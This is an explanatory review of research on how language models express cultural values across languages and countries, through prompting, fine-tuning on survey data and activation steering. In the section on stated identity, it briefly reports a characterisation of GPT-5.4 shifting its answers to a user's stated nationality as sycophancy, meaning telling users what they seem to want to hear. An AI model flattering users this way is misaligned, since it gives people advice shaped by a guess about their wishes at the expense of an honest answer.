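Users of different languages may ask for different things, so the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values users expressed. Differences between languages remained, and were largest in whether Claude leaned toward warmth or rigor, and toward candor or execution. Claude leaned most toward warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and toward rigor in English and Russian. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. It leaned toward candor in Dutch, where it admitted its own errors more, and toward execution in Indonesian. Anthropic suggests that two people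 asking about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could come away with different impressions of how good it is.

These axes describe the manner of a reply more than its position on a moral question. In Indonesian, Claude could advise someone to cut off his relatives or to make peace with them, and either reply could be warm or rigorous. The results therefore don't show whether replying in Indonesian brings Claude closer to Indonesian values.

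The four axes together account for 15 percent of the variation in Claude's values. The technique picks out whatever differs most from one conversation to the next, and most conversations don't involve family duty or religion. A large cultural difference on a subject that rarely comes up could easily fall in the remaining 85 percent.

The study also can't separate the effect of the language from that of the people who use it, because it did nothing equivalent to asking the same question in four ways. Requests in Hindi may differ from requests in Russian in ways the controls miss. Claude also did the labelling, so it might count polite forms as warmth in one language and overlook them in another.

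Anthropic doesn't yet know what causes the differences. It suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data, or that the data for some languages contains more professional writing. It also hasn't decided how much variation it wants, since Claude's constitution doesn't specify how values should vary between languages.

### Better ways to name a country

The effect of naming a country might depend on how the prompt uses the name. In 2024, AlKhamissi and colleagues tried anthropological prompting, which asks a model to reason about a person's background and culture before answering. They gave four models personas based on WVS respondents in Egypt and the United States, with details such as age, sex, region, education and social class. According to Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, the method brought the models' answers closer to those of people from underrepresented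 backgrounds and made the match more even across social classes and levels of education. All the models still matched the Americans better than the Egyptians.

In the same year, Choenni and Shutova proposed in-context self-alignment, which puts other survey questions and a country's answers to them in the prompt before a new question. The model can then continue the pattern instead of relying on what it associates with the country's name. The method improved alignment in five models, but it works only for countries with suitable survey data.

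Newer tests have mostly gone back to naming the country. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (December 2025), Luther and Brown followed their earlier comparison of American and Chinese models with a test of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each model answered Hofstede's questionnaire 50 times with no country named, then 50 times for each of China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States.

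When the prompt named the country, the total distance to all six countries fell for seven of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.1's total fell from 1,037 to 792 points, or 24 percent (the paper gives 31 percent, which is the change divided by the new total). Llama 3.1 moved further away from five of the six countries.

The results by country were less encouraging. Across the eight models, the total distance fell by 22 percent for India, 19 percent for Japan, 17 percent for China and 13 percent for the United States, but rose by 4 percent for Iran and 14 percent for France. When told to answer for France, every model was closer to the United States than to France. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, was 209 points from France and 60 from the United States. Luther and Brown take this as a sign that American culture dominates how the models represent the West. But they again centred Hofstede's formulas on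 50, which favours the United States, so it is uncertain how far the models' answers were from France's values.

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, a July 2026 workshop paper, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues compared three ways of naming a country in a prompt. They told the model that the user was from the country, told it to answer as a person from there, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer. A fourth prompt used the local language without naming the country. They put 101 WVS questions to four models in 13 combinations of language and country. All the prompts were in the local language, so they didn't test English prompts that named places such as Jordan or China.

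They measured how much closer each prompt brought a model to people's answers than its default answer in English. On this scale, the default answers were between 0.31 and 0.37 away from people's, and 1 is the largest possible distance. Positive numbers mean that the model came closer:

| Model | Language only | User is from the country | Model answers as a person from there | Model predicts the answer |
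|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which the three prompts that named a country worked almost equally well. Even for GPT-5.4, asking for a prediction reduced the distance between the model's answers and the country's by only about a fifth. Some distance has to remain, because the models gave one answer per question and people disagree. If 60 percent of people in a country say yes and 40 percent say no, the best single answer is 0.4 away. Gemini's high score excludes the 21 percent of questions for which it gave no usable prediction.

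Jordan gained the most in three of the models, and Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also ranked high. Wedgwood and colleagues point out that people in these countries differ visibly from the models' defaults on prominent subjects such as religion. The gains were largest for religiosity, gender roles and the importance of work and material security. The models did much worse on trust in institutions and democracy.

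Models reproduce large differences between countries more easily than small ones. Jordanians are more religious than the people whose answers resemble the model's default, and a model can get that right from a rough idea of the country. Their trust in their courts or parliament depends on recent events and local experience, so a rough idea doesn't help much. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, because a model whose default answers are already close to a country's has little room to improve. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found something similar, with some of the strongest matches on the importance of religion and on sex outside marriage, where countries differ a lot.

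This may also help explain why naming a country can backfire when its values are already close to the model's default, as it did when Tao and colleagues named Finland. Even a carefully worded prompt, which Khan and colleagues tuned with software, left a large gap.

### Stereotypes and stated identity

The main risk of naming a country is that the model may answer with a stereotype. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté came across some by accident. When they asked Gemini for an ideal job from a Dutch person's perspective, it described running bike tours past cheese factories, windmills and tulip fields. Llama, answering as a Russian, several times began with the word "Comrade". Stereotypes like these are easy to spot in text but much harder to see in a survey score, where they can even count as success. If most people in a country are religious, a model that answers as if everyone there were devout will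 move closer to the national average.

Prompts that name an occupation instead of a country also shift the values a model expresses. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) told five open models to answer as people in 234 occupations and placed the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Most stayed on the self-expression side, near Western countries. Within that area, answers for auditors and insurance underwriters were more secular, those for jobs in religion were more traditional, and those for designers and therapists were further toward self-expression. The study compared these answers with national data rather than surveys of people in each occupation, so the differences show only what the models associate with each job.

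A researcher who asks a model to predict a typical Jordanian's answer wants the typical answer, but a Jordanian who asks for advice may want something else. Wedgwood and colleagues leave open how much a model should adapt when someone asking for advice mentions their country, since a user who says where they are from hasn't asked for a different answer. People mention their country for many reasons. Someone who writes "I am from India" in a question about divorce, for example, may only want the model to apply Indian law.

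Jeripity Venkata describes GPT-5.4's reaction to the stated country as a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. But a model can only use nationality to guess what someone wants to hear, and the guess may be wrong. If Barkin's friend had added that he was from Indonesia, ChatGPT might have advised him to seek consensus with his relatives. Many Indonesians would welcome that advice, but he may have turned to a chatbot because he had already tried that. Asking what he had tried and what he hoped would happen would have given the model more information than his nationality.

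## Can training on local data give a model a culture's values?

Training on local data can move a model's answers closer to those of a chosen population, even on questions not included in the training. But it can also make the model worse at reflecting how much members of that population disagree. Most of the evidence comes from survey questions, and few researchers have tested whether this kind of training improves advice.

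Researchers usually fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small, specialised set of examples. Many leave the model unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that alters its calculations. A developer could then keep one model and attach a different adapter for each country. Someone like Barkin's friend might get locally suitable advice without describing Indonesia in every prompt.

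### Fifty survey questions and their paraphrases

In 2024, Li and colleagues built CultureLLM from only 50 World Values Survey questions on seven topics, including religion, migration and security. They paired each question with a culture's average answer. For example, on whether men make better political leaders than women, the training answer was "disagree" for English-speaking culture and "strongly agree" for Arabic culture.

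Fifty examples are too few for fine-tuning, so the researchers had GPT-4 reword each question and kept the original answer. GPT-4 first rewrote the whole sentence, then suggested synonyms for single words. After each step, a program discarded versions whose meaning seemed too different. This added about ten paraphrases per question, but not all kept the meaning. One changed the goal of making one's parents proud to bringing them "vanity". Even a good paraphrase only helps a model recognise the same question in other words and adds no new information about the culture.

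Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 separately for nine cultures, for about $6 per model. They also trained one model on all nine cultures, adding an instruction before each question to name the culture. All the training text was in English.

In most of their tests, the models judged whether a text contained something like hate speech, a threat or spam, rather than answering questions about values. These tests used 68,607 texts in nine languages. Models were graded by F1 score, which combines the share of offending texts a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. On average, the culture-specific models scored 8.1 percent higher than GPT-3.5, 9.5 percent higher than Google's Gemini Pro, and roughly the same as GPT-4.

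These were new tasks rather than more survey questions, and the researchers added a smaller test of open-ended writing. They expected survey answers to help because people's attitudes tend to match their behaviour. However, a model can get better at detecting spam without getting closer to a population's values.

### Training a model on its own answers

In *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024) tried to align a model with different cultures without using human answers. Their method, CultureSPA, uses what the model already associates with each country. They showed a small Llama 3 model 260 WVS questions and had it write about 13,000 similar ones. The model then answered each new question once with no country named and once as a person from each of 18 countries.

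Whenever naming a country changed the model's answer, the researchers kept the new answer as a training example. For instance, if the model called religion "not very important" by default but "very important" when answering as a Nigerian, the second answer would become a training example for Nigeria, even though nobody had put the question to a Nigerian. The researchers kept 62,127 examples, about 27 percent of all the answers given for a named country.

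The method can strengthen a stereotype as easily as accurate knowledge, so it is important to check the model against real people's answers. On actual World Values Survey (WVS) questions, the model's average similarity to each country's most common answers rose from 66.2 to 67.3 out of 100, and to 68.0 in a version where the model compared cultures before answering. The basic version raised Nigeria's score from 60.5 to 62.8 but lowered Ethiopia's from 61.9 to 60.5.

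The prompts named the country both before and after training, so these small gains came on top of cultural prompting. But the untrained model reached the same average, 67.3, when the prompt included five real survey answers from the country. One model trained for all 18 countries did better than a separate model for each. The test questions came from the same survey as the examples, so the results don't show whether the model's advice changed.

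### What survey answers leave out

If an adapter has learned a culture's norms, it should work better for that culture than adapters trained for other cultures. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, tested this with the CultureLLM method. They trained an adapter for each of ten cultures on WVS answers, then had every adapter identify offensive language in texts from every culture. They summarised the results in a distinctiveness score:

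distinctiveness = average over cultures of (F1 score of the culture's own adapter / best F1 score of any adapter)

If the Korean adapter scored 30 on Korean texts and the Turkish adapter scored 40 on them, Korea would contribute 30/40, or 0.75, to the average. With survey data alone, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.76, and adapters did not generally do best on their own culture.

Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that survey training makes cultures more alike, but this score can't establish that. Ten identical adapters would score a perfect 1, because each would tie for best on its own culture. A score of 0.76 means the adapters differed, but not in ways that matched the cultures they were supposed to represent.

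Training on survey answers also affected factual knowledge. The researchers measured this with MMLU, a set of exam questions on subjects such as mathematics and biology, where a country's values should make no difference. Llama's score fell from 45.4 before training to an average of 42.8 afterwards, and the adapters' scores ranged from 40.1 to 46.1 depending on the culture.

The researchers then added two kinds of text to the survey answers: Wikipedia articles about each culture, and NormAd, a collection of everyday situations that illustrate social norms. In this table, the first number in each cell is distinctiveness and the second is the MMLU score:

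| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey only | 0.76 / 42.8 | 0.81 / 45.3 | 0.92 / 68.3 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 / 49.0 | 0.80 / 47.1 | 0.90 / 68.2 |
| Survey and norm scenarios | 0.89 / 50.4 | 0.83 / 55.2 | 0.94 / 67.5 |
| All three | 0.76 / 52.6 | 0.73 / 64.9 | 0.86 / 67.3 |

The paper's summary reports that the added texts consistently improved distinctiveness, but only combining survey answers with norm scenarios improved it in all three models. Adding Wikipedia to the survey answers slightly lowered it in two of them, and using all three sources together did not raise it in any.

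Llama and Gemma both recovered factual performance when the researchers added more text. However, Gemma's MMLU score fell to 8.1 after training on norm scenarios alone, far below chance on four-option questions. The researchers suspect it had become worse at following instructions. MMLU scores therefore partly measure whether a model still gives usable answers, and a drop doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost factual knowledge.

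Norm scenarios may help because they connect a value to an action. A survey can show that people in a country value respect for elders, but a scenario can show that this means a guest should wait for the oldest person to start eating. Arif and colleagues found a similar gap in models, which could pick the behaviour that fitted a value but often failed to recommend it. The offensive-language test was a new format for the adapters, but it did not involve advice either.

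### How training can erase disagreement

CultureLLM learned one answer per culture for each question, so it could not learn how much people within a culture disagreed. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tested whether training on individual respondents' answers would solve this problem, using WVS data from 12 countries.

For each respondent, Ziaei used a persona of about 60 words. It gave the person's age, sex, country and religion, how much they trusted others, how active they were in their community, and roughly where they stood on both axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. Given the persona and a question, the model predicted the number the person had chosen.

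Fine-tuning used 15 questions, including ones about divorce, happiness and making one's parents proud. The test used six others, on the importance of family, men as political leaders, confidence in religious institutions, confidence in the government, homosexuality and wife-beating. Most of the training runs used 100,000 respondent-question pairs, and the test used 10,000.

Ziaei counted how often a model predicted a respondent's exact answer. To check whether the predictions also varied as much as people's answers did, the study calculated a spread ratio for each question in each country and averaged the results:

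spread ratio = standard deviation of the model's answers / standard deviation of people's answers

A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers vary as much as people's, and 0 means that the model gives everyone in the country the same answer. These are the results for two families of models:

| Model | Exact matches | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base model | 50.3% | 1.22 |
| Tulu 3 70B, after instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 |
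| Tulu 3 70B, after preference training | 49.7% | 0.64 |
| The same model, fine-tuned on survey preferences | 57.9% | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, as released | 38.4% | 0.73 |
| The same model, fine-tuned on survey answers | 52.9% | 0.68 |
| The same model, fine-tuned on survey preferences | 53.0% | 0.62 |

Tulu 3 is a version of Llama 3.1 whose developer released a copy after each stage of post-training. Most of the loss of spread in its predictions came from ordinary instruction tuning, before Ziaei added any survey data. Fine-tuning on the survey then made the predictions more accurate but reduced their spread further. This further loss was small when Qwen learned directly from people's answers, and larger when either model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

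The fine-tuned Tulu model had the most exact matches of the 16 models in the study, matching 57.9 percent of respondents. Giving each country's most common answer to every question would have matched 63.2 percent. That approach requires knowing the survey results in advance, but it shows that a method can score well on accuracy while ignoring disagreement within each country.

Suppose 100 people share a persona, and 60 answer yes to a question while 40 answer no. A model that always says yes will match 60 of them. A model that says yes at random 60 percent of the time represents the group better, but it will match only about 52, because 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A model can therefore score higher on exact matches by turning a 60/40 split into 100/0.

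Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use exact matches as its target. It uses cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to the answer a person actually chose. If p is the probability of yes, the average penalty for this group is:

penalty = −0.6 × log(p) − 0.4 × log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p is 0.6, so a model that learned perfectly would reproduce the 60/40 split. But yes is the most likely answer for everyone with this persona. If a program always takes the most likely answer, as in Ziaei's main tests, the results leave out the 40 people who said no.

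Choosing answers at random, according to their probabilities, should then restore those people's answers. When Ziaei tried this with the fine-tuned Tulu model, only 3.7 percent of the answers changed, and the spread ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51. The model had apparently come to assign almost all the probability to a single answer for each question.

The preference training that Ziaei used can produce that kind of certainty. Each training pair contained the answer a respondent gave and a different answer from someone else. In the example, 60 percent of the pairs would favour yes and 40 percent would favour no. If training continued until the penalty could fall no further, the result would be:

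odds of yes after training = odds of yes before training × (60/40)^(1/β)

The setting β limits how far training can move the model, and Ziaei set it to 0.05. If the model started at even odds, a 60/40 split would then become odds of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. Training normally stops well before reaching that ratio, but the formula shows why random sampling may not restore a minority view.

By one measure, the fine-tuned models' answers did move closer to people's. For Tulu, the average Wasserstein distance between the two fell from 0.69 to 0.55. The centre of the model's answers moved closer to the centre of people's, which outweighed the effect of the narrower spread.

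The loss of spread varied widely between countries. The fine-tuned Tulu model kept 87 percent of the human spread for Great Britain and 79 percent for Australia, but only 28 percent for Indonesia, 16 percent for Ethiopia and 11 percent for Nigeria. The base model had no such gap between Western and other countries. The gap appeared with instruction tuning and grew with survey fine-tuning. The Qwen models had little or no gap, so the problem also depends on the starting model.

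Ziaei estimated how much of the loss comes from the limits of a 60-word persona. If a model always gave the average answer of people with the same persona, its spread ratio would be about 0.31 on average across countries. The ratios for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya were below the estimates for those countries, so the model ignored differences that the personas did describe. The ratios for Western countries were well above their estimates, but that isn't necessarily better, because the spread ratio measures how much the answers vary, not whether the model gives different answers to the right people.

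The fine-tuned Tulu model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents on the question of whether a man can be justified in beating his wife. The average answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). GPT-4o, without any survey training, also did not vary its answer to this question, so fine-tuning may not be the cause. Most developers would want a model to say "never" when giving advice, but the task here was to predict what people had answered.

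Ziaei tried several remedies. Rewarding Qwen more for answers that were more common among people cut its spread ratio to 0.21, because always giving the most common answer earned the highest reward. Sending 5 percent of the questions to an untuned model instead of Tulu raised the spread ratio from 0.51 to 0.62, and Nigeria's from 0.13 to 0.36. In a separate test, GPT-4o estimated the percentage of people who would choose each answer, and a program drew answers from those estimates. The resulting spread ratio, 1.34, was too high.

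All these results are for new questions from the same survey, in the same format. Six questions are also too few to show how often fine-tuning reduces disagreement on other subjects.

### Training on selected groups

In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (September 2026), Czolgowski and Iyasele trained models only on answers from the groups the models had predicted worst. They defined 63 groups in China, Slovakia and the United States by sex, age and education, and compared each group's answers on the importance of God with 100 answers from a model.

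Bielik-11B, a Polish model, did worst with five American groups. For example, when it answered as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, it chose 5 out of 10 about 90 percent of the time, whereas 37 percent of actual men in that group chose 10. The researchers trained an adapter on the five groups' most common answers to 236 questions unrelated to religion. The training used 1,180 examples and took less than 15 minutes.

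On the question about God, Bielik's answers moved closer to people's in all five groups, and the distance fell by 16.8 percent on average. This shows some transfer to a new topic, although the format was the same and the test had only one question.

After the training, though, Bielik's worst results shifted from Americans to elderly Chinese people. Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that the training moved the errors instead of removing them. This may be because the adapter made Bielik's answers more religious in general, which would bring them closer to those of many Americans and further from those of the Chinese respondents, 52 percent of whom had given God the lowest possible importance. A developer who measured only the five American groups would have missed the poor results for elderly Chinese people.

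The opposite strategy is to train on answers that people agree on. In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) described World Values Survey respondents by 11 characteristics, including country, age, income, occupation, religion and language. They found that religion, income or occupation predicted answers on some subjects better than country did. This suggests that a label such as "Indonesian" leaves out much of the information a model would need.

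Zhu and colleagues removed a question for a profile unless everyone with that profile gave the same answer. But only about 32.8 percent of the samples shared a profile with another sample. The rest had no matching profile to compare against, so most of the data seems to have passed without a real test of agreement. The filter removed about 9.2 percent of the samples and left 56,152, which covered 16 questions in ten countries.

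The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and a program rewards the good ones. The model reasoned about how the profile might relate to the question, chose an answer, and received a reward for an exact match. For a group split 60/40, this reward would again favour always giving the majority's answer. Removing groups whose members disagree avoids the conflict, but then the model never learns from their disagreement.

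Zhu and colleagues designed three tests: new profiles from the same countries, eight new countries such as Nigeria and Iran, and questions about seven new kinds of values. On new profiles, their version of Qwen3-8B was right 48.6 percent of the time, compared with 48.5 percent for GPT-4o and 45.1 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Training therefore let a small model match much larger ones. But the profiles in that test had gone through the same filter, so it doesn't show how well the model handles groups that disagree. All three tests used survey questions with fixed answers, so none of them covered giving advice.

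### One adapter for China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka

A developer who wants to serve many countries also has to decide whether to train a separate adapter for each. PlurVA-LLM-2026, a competition in which teams built systems for the same data, tested this choice in practice. The data combined Pancasila-Dilemmas, the Indonesian test described earlier, with two other datasets. D2VBench presents conflicts between values in everyday life in China, with four options and one accepted answer. LKValues draws on the values of people in Sri Lanka, with questions in Sinhala, the country's most widely spoken language. For each question, a system has to decide whether one, both or neither of two statements is right.

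Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026) describe one team's entry in *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*. They trained a single adapter for Llama 3.1 8B on 790 Chinese, 366 Indonesian and 203 Sri Lankan questions. In the prompt, they specified which country's values to apply and which value the question tested. Because the Sri Lankan set was small, they added 85 questions from school subjects such as civics and health.

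The shared adapter averaged 79.6 percent accuracy, compared with 77.0 percent for three separate adapters. Almost all of the improvement was for Indonesia (71.5 percent, up from 68.7) and Sri Lanka (89.0 percent, up from 83.4), while the Chinese score was nearly unchanged. Some of Sri Lanka's gain came from the extra school questions, since the shared adapter reached 87.3 percent without them. The Sri Lankan score later rose to 91.6 percent after an adjustment to how confident the model had to be before accepting a Sri Lankan statement.

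The team also compared two ways of using the five human answers to each Indonesian question. Training only on the most common answer gave 65.1 percent accuracy. The other method made a separate training example from each person's answer, so if three people chose one option and two chose another, the training data kept the 60/40 split. This gave 68.9 percent, so keeping the minority views helped the model predict the majority's choice. But the competition scored only the model's final choice, so the result doesn't show whether the model kept the split in its answers.

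The final Indonesian score is close to the 72 percent that Supryadi and colleagues reported for the best models they tested, even though Llama 3.1 8B is small and dates from 2024. This suggests that a few hundred local examples can make up for much of a model's smaller size on this kind of test. The test questions were new to the model, but they came from the same sources and had the same formats as its training questions. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke also didn't set aside any labelled examples for an independent check, so small differences between their methods may not be reliable.

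### From survey answers to advice

The most direct evidence about advice comes from *PLURAL*, in which Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) turned survey answers into conversations and then trained on them. They selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey (WVS) with the European Values Study. They kept questions about what people ought to do and left out those about personal habits or how the world works.

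For each survey respondent, a language model wrote a request for help that involved the person's stated values, a reply that fitted those values, and a plausible reply that did not. It then expanded both replies to sound like a chatbot's advice. Three models from different companies shared this work and produced about 500,000 examples. A classifier could identify a respondent's country from these examples 78 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent from the original survey answers and 20 percent by chance. The examples had therefore kept most of the differences between countries.

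Agarwal and colleagues used preference training to make separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested them on 900 open-ended dilemmas, such as whether an employer should give bonuses equally or according to merit. The dilemmas came from LLM-GLOBE, a test for language models based on the GLOBE study. GLOBE surveyed more than 17,300 middle managers and scored their societies on different dimensions from those of the WVS. Both the format and the values framework were therefore new to the models.

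GPT-5 Mini rated the models' replies on nine GLOBE dimensions, and the researchers compared the average ratings with each country's scores. Training reduced the average error by up to 27.7 percent compared with strong alternatives. These included naming the country in the prompt and training on Community Alignment, a collection of preferences between chatbot replies from people in five countries. GPT-5 Mini had also helped write the training examples, so it may have favoured replies that resembled its own style.

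The researchers therefore also asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two replies was more typical of their country's values. Participants tended to choose the reply from the model trained on PLURAL. The comparison used the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' ratings differed most, so the difference would probably be harder to notice in ordinary conversations. The main automatic test compared averages, so it couldn't detect the loss of disagreement that Ziaei found after similar preference training.

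The evaluators also judged what was typical of their country rather than what advice they would want, so neither test shows whether someone like Barkin's friend would find the advice useful.

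## Can cultural values be adjusted inside the network?

Researchers can shift the values in a model's answers by changing numbers inside the network while it runs, without retraining it. This technique, called steering, has moved small open models' answers much closer to some countries' survey results. But steering toward one value usually shifts others too, and most tests use short questions with fixed options.

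Steering requires access to the inside of the network. Barkin's friend couldn't have steered ChatGPT, but OpenAI could have, and anyone running an open model on their own computer can steer that model.

### How to build a steering vector

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. After each layer, every word or piece of a word has a hidden state, a list of numbers, often thousands long, that holds what the network has computed so far. These numbers, also called activations, are the next layer's input, so changing them can change the model's answer.

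A steering vector is a direction added to a model's internal activations to shift its output toward a chosen trait. To build one for secular values, a researcher gives the model a set of dilemmas with secular answers, then the same dilemmas with traditional answers, and records the activations at one layer. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = average activation for secular answers − average activation for traditional answers

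When the model gets a new question, a program adds a multiple of this vector to the hidden state h:

h′ = h + α × v

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes toward traditional values. Here is an imaginary model whose hidden states have only two numbers:

| Dilemma | Secular answer | Traditional answer |
|---|---|---|
| Should a company drop religious holidays? | (5, 2) | (1, 1) |
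| Should a child learn independence or obedience? | (4, 1) | (0, 2) |

The averages are (4.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 1.5), so v is (4, 0). The second number also differed between the answers to each dilemma, but in opposite directions, so the differences cancelled out. Using many dilemmas removes more of these accidental differences. If a new question produces the hidden state (1, 3) and α is 0.5, the steered state is (1, 3) + 0.5 × (4, 0) = (3, 3).

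The effect on the answer depends on the later layers. Suppose they use the first number as the score for the secular answer and the second as the score for the traditional one. The model then converts the scores into a probability:

P(secular) = e^(secular score) / (e^(secular score) + e^(traditional score))

Steering raises this probability from 12 to 50 percent. In a real network, the later layers combine the numbers in far more complicated ways, so researchers have to measure the effect instead of calculating it in advance.

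### Moving models across the cultural map

In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) tried to move three small models along both axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn the ten survey questions behind the map into dilemmas about family, work or the law. The question about the importance of religion, for example, became a choice between supporting and opposing a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones.

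The researchers selected 600 scenarios by hand, using half to build the vectors and half to test them. The model chose between options A and B, in random order, and its score was the probability it gave to the secular or self-expressive option. This method avoids refusals, which rose to 30 percent for Llama when the researchers asked the survey questions directly with a detailed national profile in the prompt.

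The researchers gave both the survey and the scenarios to 65 Vietnamese people to check whether the two measured the same values. The paper reports a significant relationship for six of the ten questions. For one of these, trust, the correlation was −0.30, so people who said they trusted others apparently chose the trusting option less often. At most five questions therefore worked as intended, including those on the importance of God (0.65) and respect for authority (0.58).

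The researchers then applied a weak push (α = 0.2) at each layer in turn and kept the four layers where it changed the answers most consistently. These were layers 16 to 19 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, layers 12 to 15 of 34 in Gemma 3 4B, and layers 8, 9, 11 and 12 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B. The test shows where a push is most effective, but the network may also represent values in other layers.

Increasing α moved the models further until about 0.5 or 0.6. The researchers report that larger values had no further effect, although the search they describe stopped at 0.6. Some levelling off is inevitable because a probability can't rise above 1. Stronger steering also made the text less fluent.

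The best results came from combining a vector with a detailed prompt that described a typical person from the country. This table shows the distance on the map between each model and the real national positions, averaged over Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam:

| Model | Default | Detailed prompt only | Detailed prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.1 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
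| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Qwen moved almost all the way, while Llama barely moved. Combining the prompt and the vector did not bring Gemma significantly closer to Denmark, a failure that is not visible in the averages. Gemma was closer with the prompt alone (1.2 units away) than with both (1.6).

The distances show that the researchers could move a model to a known position, but not that the model could find that position without the survey data. They chose α separately for each country to minimise the distance to its survey results, and they wrote the detailed prompts from the country's answers to the same ten questions. Some of these prompts look wrong. They describe the typical Dane as "Not very happy" and the typical Mexican as "Not at all happy", which suggests that someone read the happiness scale backwards.

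The combined steering method also lowered accuracy on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, from 60.8 to 53.6 percent for Gemma, from 73.4 to 70.0 percent for Qwen and from 58.5 to 57.5 percent for Llama.

### When one axis moves the other

The vectors for the two axes moved the models along nearly the same path. Dang and colleagues call this entanglement and measure it with a ratio:

E = movement on the other axis / movement on the intended axis

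A ratio of 0 would mean that only the intended axis moved. If a push toward secular values moved a model 1 unit on that axis and 0.8 units toward self-expression, the ratio would be 0.8. These are the results with and without a detailed prompt:

| Model | All scenarios, vector only | All scenarios, vector and prompt | Workplace, vector only | Workplace, vector and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
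| Qwen3-4B | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Adding the prompt lowered the overall ratio in all three models, but only Llama's fell by much. Llama's ratio fell furthest in legal scenarios, from 0.52 to 0.36. In workplace scenarios, the ratio rose slightly in every model. The changes for Gemma were smaller than the variation the researchers report around each figure, so they may be noise.

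Dang and colleagues suggest that the vector acts on the part of the network that represents values, while the prompt helps determine which way those values move. They didn't test this explanation, but a simple geometric example shows how it could work. Suppose the vector moves a model by 1 unit on the intended axis and 0.8 on the other, and a prompt about a particular country adds 0.5 on the intended axis only. The ratio of unintended to intended movement then falls from 0.8 to 0.53. A prompt that moved the model equally on both axes would raise the ratio. The researchers also suggest that professional norms tie the two axes together especially closely, which might explain the workplace results.

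The two axes are also correlated across countries in the World Values Survey, at 0.474, and Dang and colleagues argue that the models reflect this relationship. This correlation probably explains only part of the entanglement. If countries vary by similar amounts on both axes, a country one unit higher on one axis would be about 0.47 units higher on the other on average, well below the 0.72 to 0.81 found with vectors alone.

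Developers still face a problem even though these values are also related among people. A country's people might be more traditional than a model is by default but just as supportive of petitions and personal freedom. Moving the model toward their religious views would probably also make it less supportive of both.

A vector's effect can even change with the subject. When the researchers applied a self-expression vector at α = 0.2, Qwen moved 0.15 units toward self-expression in workplace scenarios but 0.22 units toward survival values in legal ones. These shifts nearly cancelled out, so the overall average showed almost no effect. Llama moved toward survival values in all three settings, the opposite of what the formula implies. Either the researchers reversed a sign or the vector doesn't steer models toward self-expression as its name suggests.

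### Chinese Social Values in six languages

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, built vectors for single values instead of broad axes. They used 12 values that they call Chinese Social Values:

- **National:** prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony.
- **Societal:** freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law.
- **Personal:** patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness.

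The researchers describe the list as rooted in Chinese culture. The Chinese Communist Party also promotes it as the "core socialist values". Steering a model toward the list therefore brings it closer to the official values, which may differ from those people in China report in surveys.

The topics in the C-Voices dataset come from reports in People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote dilemmas in Chinese, each with one option that upheld a value and one that went against it. Two graduate students reviewed all 19,200 dilemmas and kept the 14,400 that both approved. The team then translated these into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish, bringing the total to 86,400.

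In one dilemma, the governor of a mountainous county must decide whether to approve resorts that would bring growth but damage wildlife habitats. Approval counts as support for freedom because it emphasises local governments' freedom to choose their own path. On a scale from 0 (completely unlike its choice) to 4 (very much like it), Mistral-7B rated approval 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian. The language can therefore change the rating greatly, but an option can also fit its label loosely, since many people who value freedom would protect the habitats.

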